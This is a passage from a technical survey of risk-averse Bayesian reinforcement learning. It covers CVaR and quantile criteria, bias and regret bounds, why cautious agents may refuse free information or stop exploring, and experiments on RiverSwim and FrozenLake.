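Another warehouse test fixed the data at 30 observations and varied the demand at deployment. The risk-averse policies did better than the risk-neutral one when mean demand was below 3, and the robust policies did better still. However, the paper gives the tested range as 3 to 5, so it is unclear how far below 3 the test went.

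### How large the bias is

Wang and Zhou also bound the gap between the risk-adjusted value and the true value. Their bound shrinks as $O^{-1/3}$, where $O$ is the smallest number of observations for any relevant pair. It proves convergence but is very loose. For the coin game at $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, it is uninformative until every pair has more than 8 billion observations.

Two later papers describe the gap much more precisely for a fixed policy. Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, treat CVaR, and Song, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*, treat the posterior quantile, or VaR. For the quantile, the average error that one application of the equation introduces in state $s$ is approximately

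$$b(s) \approx \frac{z_\alpha\,\sigma(s)}{\sqrt{n(s)}}.$$

Here $z_\alpha$ is the $\alpha$-quantile of the standard normal distribution, $\sigma(s)$ is the standard deviation of the next state's value under the true model, and $n(s)$ is the number of times the agent has taken the policy's action in $s$. The formula holds because, with enough data, the posterior for the expected next-state value is nearly normal, with standard deviation $\sigma(s)/\sqrt{n(s)}$. For CVaR, $-\varphi(z_\alpha)/\alpha$ replaces $z_\alpha$, where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density.

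| Tail fraction α | Multiplier for VaR | Multiplier for CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −2.33 | −2.67 |
| 0.1 | −1.28 | −1.75 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.80 |
| 0.9 | +1.28 | −0.19 |

A quantile below the median penalises rarely visited states, the median is neutral, and a quantile above the median rewards them. Song and colleagues use this to build an algorithm that moves from caution to optimism as it learns. CVaR cannot produce this optimism because its multiplier is never positive.

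Suppose a process moves to a good or a bad state with equal probability at each step, regardless of its current state. The reward is 10 in the good state and 0 in the bad one. At $\gamma = 0.9$ their true values are 55 and 45, so the next state's value has a standard deviation of 5. After 100 visits to each state, the one-step bias at $\alpha = 0.1$ is −1.28 × 5 / 10 = −0.64. The same bias recurs at every later step, for a discounted total of 0.9 × (−0.64) / (1 − 0.9) = −5.8. If exactly half the observed moves from each state led to the good one, solving the frozen equation gives values of 49.3 and 39.3, a shift of −5.7. Four times as many visits would halve the bias.

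The data also cause a random error of the same order. In this approximation, the one-step estimate is too low 90 per cent of the time at $\alpha = 0.1$, whether the agent has 100 visits or a million, although the underestimate shrinks with more data.

Wang and Zhou assume independent samples for every state-action pair, whereas Song and colleagues need only a single run of the policy, if each state keeps a positive share of the visits. Neither result covers actions the policy does not take. The visit counts for those actions do not grow, so the penalty on them does not shrink.

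### How caution compounds across states

The nested value applies a quantile at every step, which makes it hard to say what $\alpha = 0.1$ means for the policy as a whole. A more natural guarantee would be that the policy's true value exceeds some figure with posterior probability 90 per cent. Maximising that figure directly is NP-hard in general. Song and colleagues show that the frozen recursion gives a lower bound on it if each step uses a smaller quantile,

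$$\bar\alpha = 1 - (1-\alpha)^{1/S},$$

where $S$ is the number of states.

The proof starts with one model drawn from the posterior. In any state, the expected next-state value under this model is at least the $\bar\alpha$-quantile with probability at least $1-\bar\alpha$. The posteriors for different states are independent, so this holds in all $S$ states at once with probability at least $(1-\bar\alpha)^S = 1-\alpha$. When it does, applying the drawn model's ordinary Bellman update to the nested values does not lower any of them. Repeating the update converges to the policy's value under that model, which is therefore at least the nested value in every state.

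For a 90 per cent guarantee with 10 states, $\bar\alpha$ is 0.0105, so each step must use roughly the 1 per cent quantile. The multiplier changes from −1.28 to −2.31, making the penalty 1.8 times as large. With 100 states, each step must use the 0.1 per cent quantile, and the penalty is 2.4 times as large. These quantiles are also hard to estimate, since ten sampled models provide almost no information about the worst 1 per cent.

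The bound is safe but often far too cautious, because it requires that no state has a bad error, while errors in different states partly cancel. In the two-state process, $\bar\alpha$ is 0.051 and the nested value of the good state is about 7.3 below its true value. By the normal approximation, the posterior probability of a value that low is about 1 per cent, although the guarantee permits 10 per cent. In a similar process with ten equally likely states, each visited equally often, even the 34 per cent quantile at each step would be enough for the 90 per cent guarantee.

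### Learning from the agent's own actions

In the 2025 paper, the agent chooses its actions and so determines which data it collects. Wang and Zhou observe that the exact solution of the frozen equation only exploits what the agent already believes. Their algorithm therefore solves a noisy version, in which a sample of $n = \lceil 1/\alpha \rceil$ models, drawn from the posterior at the start of each episode, replaces the posterior. When $1/\alpha$ is a whole number, the CVaR of the sample is its worst value. At $\alpha = 1$, the algorithm draws a single model and acts as if it were true, which is Thompson sampling.

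The noise produces some exploration, but much less as $\alpha$ falls. The operator with two equally likely models tries the new machine only if all $n$ draws are the good model. The probability of this on any day is 1/2 at $\alpha = 1$, 1/32 at $\alpha = 0.2$ and 1/1,024 at $\alpha = 0.1$.

Wang and Zhou measure regret, the accumulated shortfall from a benchmark, in two ways. The benchmark for conventional regret is the best policy for the true environment, while for Bayesian risk regret it is the best risk-adjusted value under the agent's current posterior. Bayesian risk regret is a weak test of learning, because an operator who never tries the new machine has none, yet accumulates 0.3 units of conventional regret a day if the machine is good.

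Their first bounds are for contextual bandits, where the agent sees some features and picks an arm, and its choice doesn't affect what comes next. Both regret bounds grow as $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds, up to logarithmic factors. The constant in the Bayesian risk bound grows as $1/\alpha$. The conventional bound requires the agent to widen its posterior artificially, and at $\alpha = 0.1$ it contains a factor of about $10^{14}$, which makes it too loose to be useful for any realistic run.

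For MDPs, they have no bound for the sampling algorithm and analyse a different one. It starts every value at the maximum possible and lowers it only when the CVaR estimate plus an exploration bonus is smaller. The bonus shrinks like one over the square root of the number of visits, and the algorithm's conventional regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$, again ignoring logarithmic factors. But the bonus also outweighs the caution that CVaR adds. With 16 states, four actions, $\gamma = 0.8$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and a 95 per cent guarantee over 10,000 steps, the bonus exceeds the largest possible value until the agent has tried a state-action pair about 17,000 times, so the run would end before any value changed. Song and colleagues object to such bonuses because they are largest early on, when protection against a wrong model matters most.

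The experiments use the sampling algorithms without the bonus. In a bandit with ten arms and three features, the agents with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.2$ had lower conventional regret than Thompson sampling. The agent with $\alpha = 0.1$ had the lowest regret after about 50,000 rounds but the highest after 200,000. The versions with the widened posterior, which the conventional bound requires, did far worse than those without it.

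The other test uses Frozen Lake, with 500 repetitions for each of four probabilities of escaping from a hole. The table shows which tail fraction had the lowest conventional regret in each setting.

| Tail fraction α | Models drawn | Time (s) | Best when the escape probability is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Thompson sampling) | 1 | 10 | – |
| 0.5 | 2 | 13 | – |
| 0.2 | 5 | 21 | 0.6 and 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 34 | 0.2 |
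| 0.01 | 100 | 253 | 0.1 |

Strong caution helped when holes were hard to escape. When escape was easy, falling in did little harm and let the agent learn this, so the most cautious agent did worse by avoiding holes. The agents with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.5 had less regret than Thompson sampling in every setting.

This version of the game makes exploration easy, though. The agent knows that the ice is equally slippery everywhere and that all holes have the same escape probability, so it learns about all the ice from any move on it and about all the holes from any fall. With a separate posterior for each cell and action, it would learn nothing about the moves it avoids.

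## When free information is refused

In the tests of the BR-MDP, the agent received free data and could not decline them. A theorem shows that an agent that maximises expected reward should accept free evidence before a decision. An agent that applies a risk measure to its posterior may prefer not to see it, even if the agent is time-consistent.

### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good published the best-known proof in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, describes two forerunners, an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. Suppose an agent with belief $\mu$ has to choose an action $a$ with reward $R(a)$. Before choosing, it can see an observation $h$, which has probability $p_h$ and changes its belief to $\mu_h$. Then

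$$\max_a E_\mu[R(a)] = \max_a \sum_h p_h E_{\mu_h}[R(a)] \le \sum_h p_h \max_a E_{\mu_h}[R(a)].$$

The left side is the value of acting without the observation, and the right side is the value of acting after it. The equality holds because the expectation before an observation is the average of the expectations after it. The inequality holds because choosing a separate action for each observation is at least as good as choosing one action for all of them. The two sides are equal only if some action is best whatever the agent sees.

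The proof also works if the reward is replaced by a utility of the reward. An agent that applies entropic risk to the pooled return maximises an expected exponential utility, so free information never makes it worse off either. By David Blackwell's 1953 theorem, one source of information is at least as good as another for every expected-utility maximiser exactly when adding noise to the first source's results can reproduce the second's.

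Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unrestricted conclusion false and notes that its proof assumes that the agent updates by Bayes' rule and that looking does not change the available actions or their consequences. In a 1989 set of commentaries on the value of information, David Kelsey gives a case where looking does change them. A person may refuse a cancer test because a positive result would make it impossible to get medical insurance.

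### Two ways the proof can fail

The inspection problem meets these conditions, but both steps of the proof can fail there. The fallback again gives a reward of 0.05, and the test is right 80 per cent of the time. An agent that uses CVaR across models at $\alpha = 0.75$ and does not see the test result chooses the machine, which is worth 0.333.

Under the static criterion, the equality still holds, because a plan to use the machine whatever the result has the same expected reward under each model as using it without a test. Both are worth 0.333. The inequality fails because switching to the fallback after a bad result lowers the plan's value at the start from 0.333 to 0.297, even though it raises the value after that result from 0 to 0.05.

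The nested criterion has the opposite problem. Because it is monotone, a better choice after a bad result also raises the value at the start, from 0.293 to 0.323. But the equality fails because learning in two stages lowers the value, as it did for the payoff that depends on two coins. Merely seeing the result reduces the value of always using the machine from 0.333 to 0.293.

The next table shows how the comparison depends on the fallback. The committed and sophisticated agents both use the static criterion.

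| Fallback | Without the test | Committed, with test | Sophisticated, with test | Nested, with test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.297 | 0.323 |
| 0.08 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.315 | 0.341 |
| 0.3 | 0.333 | 0.447 | 0.447 | 0.473 |
| 0.7 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.687 | 0.713 |

The committed agent never loses by taking the test, because it can plan to ignore the result. The sophisticated agent refuses the test when the fallback is worth less than 1/9 or between 2/3 and 0.733. At 0.7, for instance, it would use the machine after a good result, although before the test it prefers the certain 0.7.

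For the nested agent, a fallback worth $f$ (up to 0.733) gives the test option a value of $0.293 + 0.6f$. The agent accepts the test when $0.6f$, the benefit of being able to switch after a bad result, exceeds the 0.04 it loses by learning in two stages. This happens when $f$ is greater than 1/15. With a fallback of 0.05 the agent refuses the test, although it would follow its plan perfectly, so time consistency does not guarantee that an agent will accept free information.

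A naive agent, or one that plans with a frozen posterior, has no reason to refuse free information, because it does not foresee that its plan will change.

### More reliable tests

If the test is always right, the agent uses a sound machine and replaces a faulty one. Both criteria then give $1/3 + 2f/3$, which is never less than the value of the machine or the fallback alone, so neither agent refuses. With a fallback of 0.05, the nested agent accepts any test that is right more than about 83 per cent of the time, while the sophisticated static agent needs more than about 90 per cent.

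Schlee shows in *The Value of Perfect Information in Nonlinear Utility Theory* that perfect information never has negative value for an agent that satisfies a weak dominance axiom. In the inspection problem, an agent that knows the state of the machine gets the best available reward in either state, so a monotone risk measure cannot rank knowing the state below any fixed choice.

Knowing the true model may not amount to perfect information, however. Suppose the arm wins with probability 0.8 or 0.2 and the fallback is again worth 0.05. An agent with the pooled criterion values the arm at 0.333. If it learned the model, it would use the arm when the odds are good and the fallback when they are bad, but before learning the model it values that plan at only 0.233. It therefore refuses the information, because chance still matters to it once the model is known. An agent averse only to model uncertainty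 would use the arm under either model, so it values the arm at 0.4 with or without the information.

### Refusal without expected utility

Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, showed that the problem extends far beyond CVaR. His argument concerns the independence condition of expected utility theory. Suppose someone prefers lottery B to lottery A and is offered two gambles on the same event. If the event happens, the first gamble gives A and the second gives B. If it does not, both give C. Independence requires the person to prefer the second gamble.

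Suppose the person violates the condition and prefers the gamble containing A. Before they choose, someone offers to tell them whether the event has happened. If they accept and the event has happened, they will pick B, so accepting amounts to taking the gamble with B. If they decline, they can take the gamble with A, which they prefer, so they decline without fearing bad news or making any mistake.

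The inspection problem under the pooled criterion is such a case. The event is a bad result, A is the machine after a bad result, B is the fallback, and C is the machine after a good result. The agent values A at 0 and B at 0.05, but it values the gamble with A at 0.333 and the gamble with B at 0.233.

So anyone who never declines free information must satisfy independence. If they also rank all lotteries consistently and have continuous preferences, they maximise expected utility.

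One objection is that the argument assumes time consistency, which is nearly equivalent to independence, so the reasoning would be circular. Wakker replies that the argument assumes only that people can predict their later choice, not that they approve of it in advance. In his account, they decline the information because they disapprove of the choice it would lead them to make.

Other reasons for refusal are harder to dismiss. Kelsey imagines a person who might decline a test for a gene that causes death at around 40, even if the result would change none of their options. Wakker answers that if the knowledge affected no future action or utility, the person should be indifferent to it, and that if it causes dread, the theory should count the dread as part of the outcome. He concedes that this reply can look circular, since it lets a defender of independence explain away any violation. He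 therefore suggests reading the paper as a proposal about what the basic terms of decision theory should mean.

The result also requires the two gambles to depend on the same event, as Sobel (1989) points out in *Commentaries on "Nonexpected utility as aversion of information"*. Suppose instead that a separate coin decides each gamble, and that C is better than B. A person who sees both coins can pick a gamble that yields C unless both coins fall badly, which cuts the probability of missing C from 1/2 to 1/4. That person may well want the information. Violating independence therefore guarantees that a person will refuse free information in some problem, but not in every problem.

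Wakker's argument does not apply to the nested agent, because it assumes that a gamble's value depends only on the final probabilities of the prizes. For the nested agent, the value also depends on the stages in which it learns them.

### Updating a set of priors

Could a different updating rule remove the conflict? *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2002) models an agent that holds a set of priors and judges each plan by its lowest expected utility over the set. CVaR has this form before the test. At $\alpha = 0.75$, the set contains every prior that puts the probability of a fault between 1/3 and 2/3.

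Epstein and Schneider's agent has a set of priors and updates each one by Bayes' rule after an observation. They prove that this agent is time-consistent exactly when the set is "rectangular". A set is rectangular if combining one prior's probabilities for the observations with any other priors' beliefs after each observation always gives a prior in the set.

After a bad result, this agent values the machine at 0.111, as if it had kept its pessimistic prior. It therefore keeps using the machine and loses nothing by seeing the test. By contrast, a CVaR agent that recalculates forms a new set around its updated belief.

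The nested criterion combines these new sets into a rectangular one. The probability of a bad result lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the fault probability lies between 0.733 and 1 after a bad result and between 0 and 0.267 after a good one. Under the most pessimistic combination, the total probability of a fault is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.267 = 0.707, compared with a maximum of 0.667 in the set without the test. The prospect of a test makes the agent more pessimistic about the machine before it has seen anything, which accounts for the loss of 0.04.

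Epstein and Schneider take the timing and content of information as fixed. If the nested agent used its rectangular set whether or not it saw the test, it would value the untested machine at 0.293 and accept the test, for a value of 0.323. Both steps of Good's proof hold for a fixed rectangular set, with the lowest expectation in place of the average. But the agent then has to treat the untested machine more pessimistically as well.

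### Recursive smooth ambiguity

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2009), in *Recursive smooth ambiguity preferences*, extend their smooth model to many periods. Their preferences are time-consistent and suit dynamic programming. Strzalecki (2013) gives the general form of such models, in which the value today is current utility plus the discounted certainty equivalent of tomorrow's value. For rewards, the smooth version is

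$$V(s,\mu) = \max_a\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma\,\phi^{-1}\Big(E_\mu\big[\phi\big(E_\theta[V(s',\mu')]\big)\big]\Big)\Big].$$

This criterion is also nested, but it treats information differently from nested CVaR. With $\phi(x) = \sqrt{x}$ and no discounting, the machine's value is 0.25 without the test. With the test, the agent uses the machine only after a good result, and the value rises to 0.321.

A short argument shows that an agent of this type accepts every free test before a single decision, provided $\phi$ is concave and the test result gives no information about the reward once the model is known. Fix an action, and let $x_\theta$ be its expected reward under model $\theta$ and $v_h$ its value after result $h$. Then

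$$E_\mu\Big[\phi\Big(\sum_h p(h\mid\theta)\,v_h\Big)\Big] \ge \sum_h p_h\,\phi(v_h) = E_\mu[\phi(x_\theta)].$$

The inequality follows from the concavity of $\phi$. The equality holds because $\phi(v_h)$ is the posterior average of $\phi(x_\theta)$, and the posteriors average to the prior. Seeing the result therefore never lowers the value of a fixed action, and letting the agent choose its action afterwards cannot lower the value either.

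The recursion, though, oddly assigns value to a test that the agent ignores. The test raises the machine's value from 0.25 to 0.314 even if the agent uses the machine whatever the result, so the agent would give up as much as 0.064 in value to have the test. This happens because the recursion redraws the model after the test, as in the BR-MDP.

### Does refusal discredit ambiguity aversion?

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, treat refusing free information as evidence against ambiguity aversion itself. Their example uses an urn with 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow in unknown proportions. A bet on "red or yellow" pays 10 with probability 2/3, so it is worth 6.67. A bet on "black or yellow" wins with probability at least 1/3, so its worst-case value is 3.33.

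Now suppose the person first learns whether the ball is yellow. If it is not, the bet on "red or yellow" wins only on red, which might have a probability of zero, while black has a probability of at least 1/3. The person therefore switches to black, the bet worth 3.33. If they foresee this, they refuse to learn whether the ball is yellow.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein call a choice rational if the person would not regret it after someone explained its consequences. They argue that, by this standard, a statistician who prefers not to look at the available data should be embarrassed. They find this preference especially strange because the theory is meant to describe people who lack reliable information, and who should therefore value information at least as much as anyone else.

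They also reject the excuse that refusing information is a form of commitment. A player in a game may commit to influence an opponent, and a smoker may throw away cigarettes because the craving is physical. But a person who refuses information is guarding only against their own way of reasoning about uncertainty, which they are free to change.

They do not accept the restriction to rectangular sets either, because it excludes ordinary observations. Their set of priors is rectangular if the person learns whether the ball is black, but not if the person learns whether it is yellow. Epstein and Schneider defend consistency on the grounds that, without it, a theory cannot predict behaviour unless it adds assumptions about how a person's earlier and later selves settle their conflict. They also show how to enlarge any set to a rectangular one. For the urn, however, the enlarged set includes the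 belief that the ball is certainly black, although only a third of the balls are. The bet on "red or yellow" is then worth nothing, so the theory no longer predicts the preference it was meant to explain.

In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi replies that refusing the information in this example also lets the person keep to their original plan, so the refusal may show a desire for commitment rather than a dislike of information. Similarly, someone who prefers an even chance of 10 or nothing to a certain 2 need not like risk, since the gamble pays 5 on average. A fair test would compare the same plan with and without the information. Anyone who could commit to any plan could always choose to ignore what they learned, so information would never harm them.

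Siniscalchi argues that a theorist should study only the preferences that people keep after reflection. If people still make the same choice after reflecting, the critic, if anyone, should be embarrassed.

Siniscalchi (2011), in *Dynamic choice under ambiguity*, adds an example in which being unable to commit reduces the value of information but leaves it positive. A person sees a signal, then guesses which of two states is true and wins a prize if the guess is right. In one version, the signal is right 80 per cent of the time under every prior, but the person has little idea which state is more likely. For a prize of 100, the signal is worth 70 to someone who can commit to following it and 10 to someone who cannot.

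The difference arises because, after either signal, one of the person's priors makes the signal certainly wrong. The worst-case chance of winning is therefore zero for following the signal and 1/9 for betting against it. So the person bets against a signal that they believe is right 80 per cent of the time. The example shows that refusal is not inevitable, but it arguably supports Al-Najjar and Weinstein better than their own urn example does.

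Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, questions whether the conflict exists. He argues that consistency should apply to the contingencies the decision maker envisages. On this view, decision makers turn down information only if accepting it would compromise other information they expected to receive.

Siniscalchi's defence works well for a static CVaR agent. The agent no longer refuses free information if it can commit to a plan, as a program easily can. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's point about freedom to change also applies more strongly to such an agent than to a person, since a designer chooses the risk measure and can replace it.

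The defence does not cover the nested CVaR agent, which refuses because it is averse to the information itself. This agent already follows its plans, so it gains nothing from commitment. It also fails Siniscalchi's proposed test, because it values the same plan (using the machine whatever the result) at 0.333 without the information and 0.293 with it.

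## Why cautious agents stop exploring, and what restores exploration

The agent gave up nothing to get the inspection result. Usually an agent learns about an action only by taking it, which can mean giving up reward. A static CVaR agent that can commit to a plan is never worse off for receiving information without such a sacrifice, but it may never give up reward to get information.

### A condition for never trying

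Suppose a known arm gives a reward of $c$ in every round and an unknown arm gives an average reward of $m(\theta)$ under model $\theta$. The agent has $T$ rounds, learns about the unknown arm only by pulling it, and maximises $J_{\text{model}}$ with CVaR at tail fraction $\alpha$. If the models with $m(\theta) < c$ have total posterior probability at least $\alpha$, the agent never tries the unknown arm, however large $T$ is.

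To prove this, take any plan and let $N_\theta$ be the expected number of times it pulls the unknown arm under model $\theta$. Its expected return is

$$E[G \mid \theta] = Tc - \big(c - m(\theta)\big)N_\theta.$$

A plan that never tries the arm earns $Tc$ under every model. Any other plan makes its first try before it has learned anything, so that try is equally likely under every model and $N_\theta$ is always positive. The plan therefore earns less than $Tc$ under every bad model. The bad models make up at least an $\alpha$ share of the posterior, and the mean over the worst $\alpha$ share cannot exceed the mean over any other $\alpha$ share, so the plan's CVaR is below $Tc$.

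Learning does not help, because under a bad model it can at best send the agent back to the known arm, and the gains under good models are outside the tail. The pooled criterion gives the same result, since its value never exceeds $J_{\text{model}}$ at the same $\alpha$ and both give $Tc$ for the known arm. Refusing to explore also leaves the posterior unchanged, so an agent that recalculates every round refuses every time. The committed, naive and sophisticated agents all behave alike here.

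The agent will pull the unknown arm even once only if it is more than $1-\alpha$ sure that the arm is at least as good as the known one. With a uniform prior over the unknown arm's success rate, the probability that the rate is below $c$ is $c$, so an agent with $\alpha = 0.1$ ignores the arm whenever the known arm's reward is 0.1 or more. The condition also explains why RA-BAMCP hardly bets at $\alpha = 0.03$, since its prior gives games with losing odds a probability of about 7 per cent.

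### A worked example

Suppose the unknown arm gives a reward of 1 with probability either 0.8 or 0.2, each equally likely under the prior, and 0 otherwise. The known arm gives 0.55. With one round left, a risk-neutral agent takes the known arm because the unknown arm's expected reward is 0.5. The next table shows the options with two rounds left.

| Plan for two rounds | If good | If bad | Mean | CVaR, α = 0.5 |
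|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known arm twice | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Try the unknown arm, keep it after a win | 1.55 | 0.68 | 1.115 | 0.68 |
| Unknown arm twice | 1.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

The risk-neutral agent tries the arm when two or more rounds are left, but the CVaR agent never tries it, even with a million rounds left. In that case, fifty trials would identify the model almost with certainty. They would lose about 18 units in expectation if the arm is bad and lead to a gain of nearly 250,000 if it is good.

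If the prior probability of the bad model is 0.25 instead, the worst half of the prior contains equal amounts of both models, so the agent's CVaR for each plan is the figure in the "Mean" column above. The agent explores when there are two or more rounds, as the risk-neutral agent did with equal priors. But if the first pull loses, the probability of the bad model rises to 0.57, and an agent that recalculates CVaR with the same $\alpha$ never tries the arm again. Even when the arm is good, the first pull loses one time in five.

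Under the nested criterion, by contrast, a BR-MDP agent that plans for its own learning, with equal priors and $\alpha = 0.5$, tries the arm when it has at least 18 rounds. Even under the bad model, the arm wins the first pull with probability 0.2, and a win raises the probability of the good model to 0.8. Because the nested criterion redraws the model at every step, the agent's plan then includes a possible gain from a bad arm turning good, which is a poor reason to explore.

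### Bandits under ambiguity

Economists usually measure how much an agent values an arm by its Gittins index, the guaranteed reward per round that the agent would consider as good as access to the arm. For a risk-neutral agent, the index rises with the horizon because it includes the value of information. With equal priors, the risk-neutral index of the arm above is 0.5 for one round and 0.56 for two, and it approaches 0.8 as the horizon grows. For the CVaR agent, the index is 0.2 at every horizon.

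*Gittins' theorem under uncertainty* (Cohen and Treetanthiploet, 2019) constructs an index for uncertainty-averse agents, motivated by the contrast between the optimism of the Gittins index and the pessimism of such agents. Its choices are optimal for independent arms under a relaxed definition of optimality. In the paper's numerical example, the agent is optimistic in some regimes and pessimistic in others.

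Anderson (2012) showed that ambiguity-averse agents have lower-than-optimal Gittins indexes but would pay more than ambiguity-neutral agents to learn an arm's true mean. In a laboratory test with six two-armed bandits, people's stated indexes were significantly too low and their offers for information significantly too high, which fits the theory. However, in the doctoral thesis *Behavioral Models of Strategies in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, Anderson (2001) found that the errors varied with the length of the game but not with small changes in the mean and variance, although ambiguity aversion predicts that such changes should affect them. The thesis suggests that mental shortcuts also contribute to the errors.

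A CVaR agent can value information more or less than a risk-neutral agent does, depending on the prior. With one round left and a prior probability of 0.25 for the bad model, knowing the model is worth 0.125 to the CVaR agent and 0.0875 to the risk-neutral one. With equal priors, it is worth nothing to the CVaR agent and 0.125 to the risk-neutral one. In that case, the CVaR agent gives no weight to the possibility that the uncertain arm is good, and if that arm is bad, it would choose the known arm even without the information.

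*Learning and self-confirming long-run biases* (Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues, 2019) studies an agent that uses the smooth ambiguity model and foresees its own later choices. At any belief where an ambiguity-neutral agent would choose an action with known odds, an ambiguity-averse agent would too. When only one action has unknown odds, the averse agent is also less likely than the neutral one to end up with the action that is truly best. The paper calls this a "certainty trap". It also explains why an agent that would pay more to learn the truth still experiments less. The agent cannot buy the truth directly, and it dislikes the only actions that could teach it something.

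In the main example, an urn is one-third black, and the share of yellow balls is equally likely to be 0, 1/3 or 2/3. Each round the agent bets on a colour and learns only whether it has won. The example uses a discount factor of 0.39 and $\phi(x) = -e^{-\lambda x}$, where a larger $\lambda$ means more ambiguity aversion. At $\lambda = 1$, betting on yellow once, and staying with it only after a win, is worth 0.554, against 0.546 for always betting on black. At $\lambda = 2$ it is worth only 0.516, so the agent always bets on black and never finds out whether the urn is two-thirds yellow.

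Patience can overcome this kind of aversion. At $\lambda = 2$, the single bet on yellow becomes worthwhile once the discount factor exceeds about 0.53. The smooth criterion always gives good models some weight, so the gains over a long enough future can outweigh the loss from a trial. CVaR gives good models no weight if bad models fill the tail.

Another example from the same paper exactly meets the condition for never trying. A monopolist knows that 90 per cent of customers will pay a low price, but thinks it equally likely that 80 per cent will pay a high price or that none will. If the monopolist maximises CVaR at any $\alpha$ up to 0.5, they would never test the high price.

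*Self-confirming equilibrium and model uncertainty* (Battigalli et al., 2015) describes the long-run effect as a "status quo bias". Experience removes the agent's uncertainty about the options it uses, but not about the others. Greater ambiguity aversion therefore means that more actions can persist indefinitely.

*Robust Experimentation in the Continuous Time Bandit Problem* (Pourbabaee, 2021) studies an agent who faces ambiguity about the noise that obscures an arm's payoffs. The agent tries the arm only if the probability that it is good exceeds a threshold, which rises with ambiguity aversion. The threshold is even higher if an expert also gives the agent unambiguous information about the arm, plausibly because the agent then has less need to learn from its own trials.

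### Two causes of non-exploration

An agent may fail to explore because its criterion penalises actions with uncertain results, or because it plans with a frozen posterior and so gives information no value, even if it is risk-neutral. The arm example separates the two causes, and the table shows when each agent first tries the unknown arm.

| Agent | Bad model has prior 0.5 | Bad model has prior 0.25 |
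|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, plans for learning | With two or more rounds | At once |
| Risk-neutral, frozen posterior | Never | At once |
| Static CVaR, α = 0.5, plans for learning | Never | With two or more rounds |
| CVaR at each step, α = 0.5, frozen posterior | Never | Never |

Either cause alone prevents exploration when the priors are equal, but with the lower prior, exploration stops only when both causes are present.

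Song and colleagues prove that a frozen agent with a fixed low quantile can fall into a "self-confirming trap". In their example, a safe action gives a reward of $c$ and returns the agent to the start. A second action gives no reward but reveals which of two models is true. Under the good model, the agent can then reach a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever. If the bad model has a probability of at least $\alpha$, the agent always takes the safe action and learns nothing. Its regret grows linearly if the good model is true and $c < \gamma^2$.

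Freezing the posterior can be enough to stop an agent from exploring, even without a low quantile. Let $\gamma = 0.9$ and let the models be equally likely. An agent that knew the good model was true would explore for any $c$ below 0.81. A risk-neutral agent that plans for learning explores if $c$ is below about 0.74, while a risk-neutral agent with a frozen posterior explores only if $c$ is below 0.405, because it plans as though it would still be unsure of the model after the revealing action. Between 0.405 and 0.74, the frozen agent therefore fails to explore when it should, even though it is not risk-averse. Below 0.405, the frozen risk-neutral agent does explore, so the low quantile is responsible for the trap.

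### RiverSwim: when exploration is necessary

Song and colleagues' experiments on RiverSwim show both causes. RiverSwim is a chain of states with a reward of 0.005 at the left end, where the agent starts, and a much larger reward at the right end. Moving left always succeeds, but the agent must keep swimming against a current to reach the right end. The tests use chains of six and ten states, with 100 runs for each method. The agents re-solve the problem from time to time with a frozen posterior and a fixed posterior quantile of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5.

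With six states, the agent at 0.1 stayed near the start, earned little more than the small reward and had the highest regret of the three. The agent at 0.5 reached the right end more often. With ten states, all three agents stayed near the start, and their regret grew roughly linearly.

Song and colleagues attribute this to the conservatism of low quantiles. That fits the six-state result but not the failure of the 0.5 agent on the longer chain. The median is roughly neutral once there are enough data, so the frozen posterior is the more likely cause of that failure. The evidence is not quite conclusive, because the median can be somewhat pessimistic when data are few. Under the uniform prior for a ten-state chain, the probability that an untried action leads to the far end has a mean of 0.1 but a median of 0.074. An agent that planned with the posterior mean would have been a better control.

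### FrozenLake: when exploration is costly

The second environment is a four-by-four FrozenLake grid with a shortcut towards the goal. With probability $\theta$, set to 0.7 or 0.9, the shortcut drops the agent into a hole instead. Each attempt to leave a hole succeeds with probability 0.2. Unlike Wang and Zhou's earlier Frozen Lake test, this one has a separate posterior for every cell and action.

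Caution helped here, and all the fixed-quantile agents had less regret than posterior sampling (Thompson sampling). A sampled model can badly underestimate the chance of falling through the shortcut, and the agent then takes the shortcut. The quantile of 0.3 generally did better than 0.5, but the more cautious 0.1 sometimes did worse than 0.3.

Randomness in the grid environment also causes some exploration. Half of all ordinary moves slip sideways, and the agent restarts in a random safe cell after each visit to the goal, so a cautious agent sees many parts of the grid that it would not have chosen to visit. In RiverSwim, by contrast, it can stay at the left end indefinitely.

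### Changing the quantile over time

Any plan that tries the unknown arm has a lower static CVaR than one that does not, by the earlier argument, so every remedy must give up some protection under the bad models. The crudest remedy is to act at random occasionally, as in the $\varepsilon$-greedy rule. Wang and Zhou warn that relying on such a policy can lead to linear regret. For example, if the unknown arm is bad, trying it in a tenth of all rounds lowers the expected reward by an average of 0.035 per round for as long as the agent runs.

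Song and colleagues instead change the quantile as the agent learns. In planning period $k$, the quantile for state $s$ and action $a$ is

$$\alpha_k(s,a) = \max\Big\{1 - \delta\, r_k(s,a)\,\frac{\ln(2k)}{\sqrt{k}},\; \alpha_{\min}\Big\}.$$

Here $r_k(s,a)$ is the number of visits to the pair divided by the average over all pairs, with unvisited pairs counted as having one visit. The designer chooses the lowest permitted quantile, $\alpha_{\min}$, and the parameter $\delta$, which controls how strongly and how long the schedule favours caution. The algorithm repeats four steps:

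1. Update the Dirichlet posterior with all the data so far.
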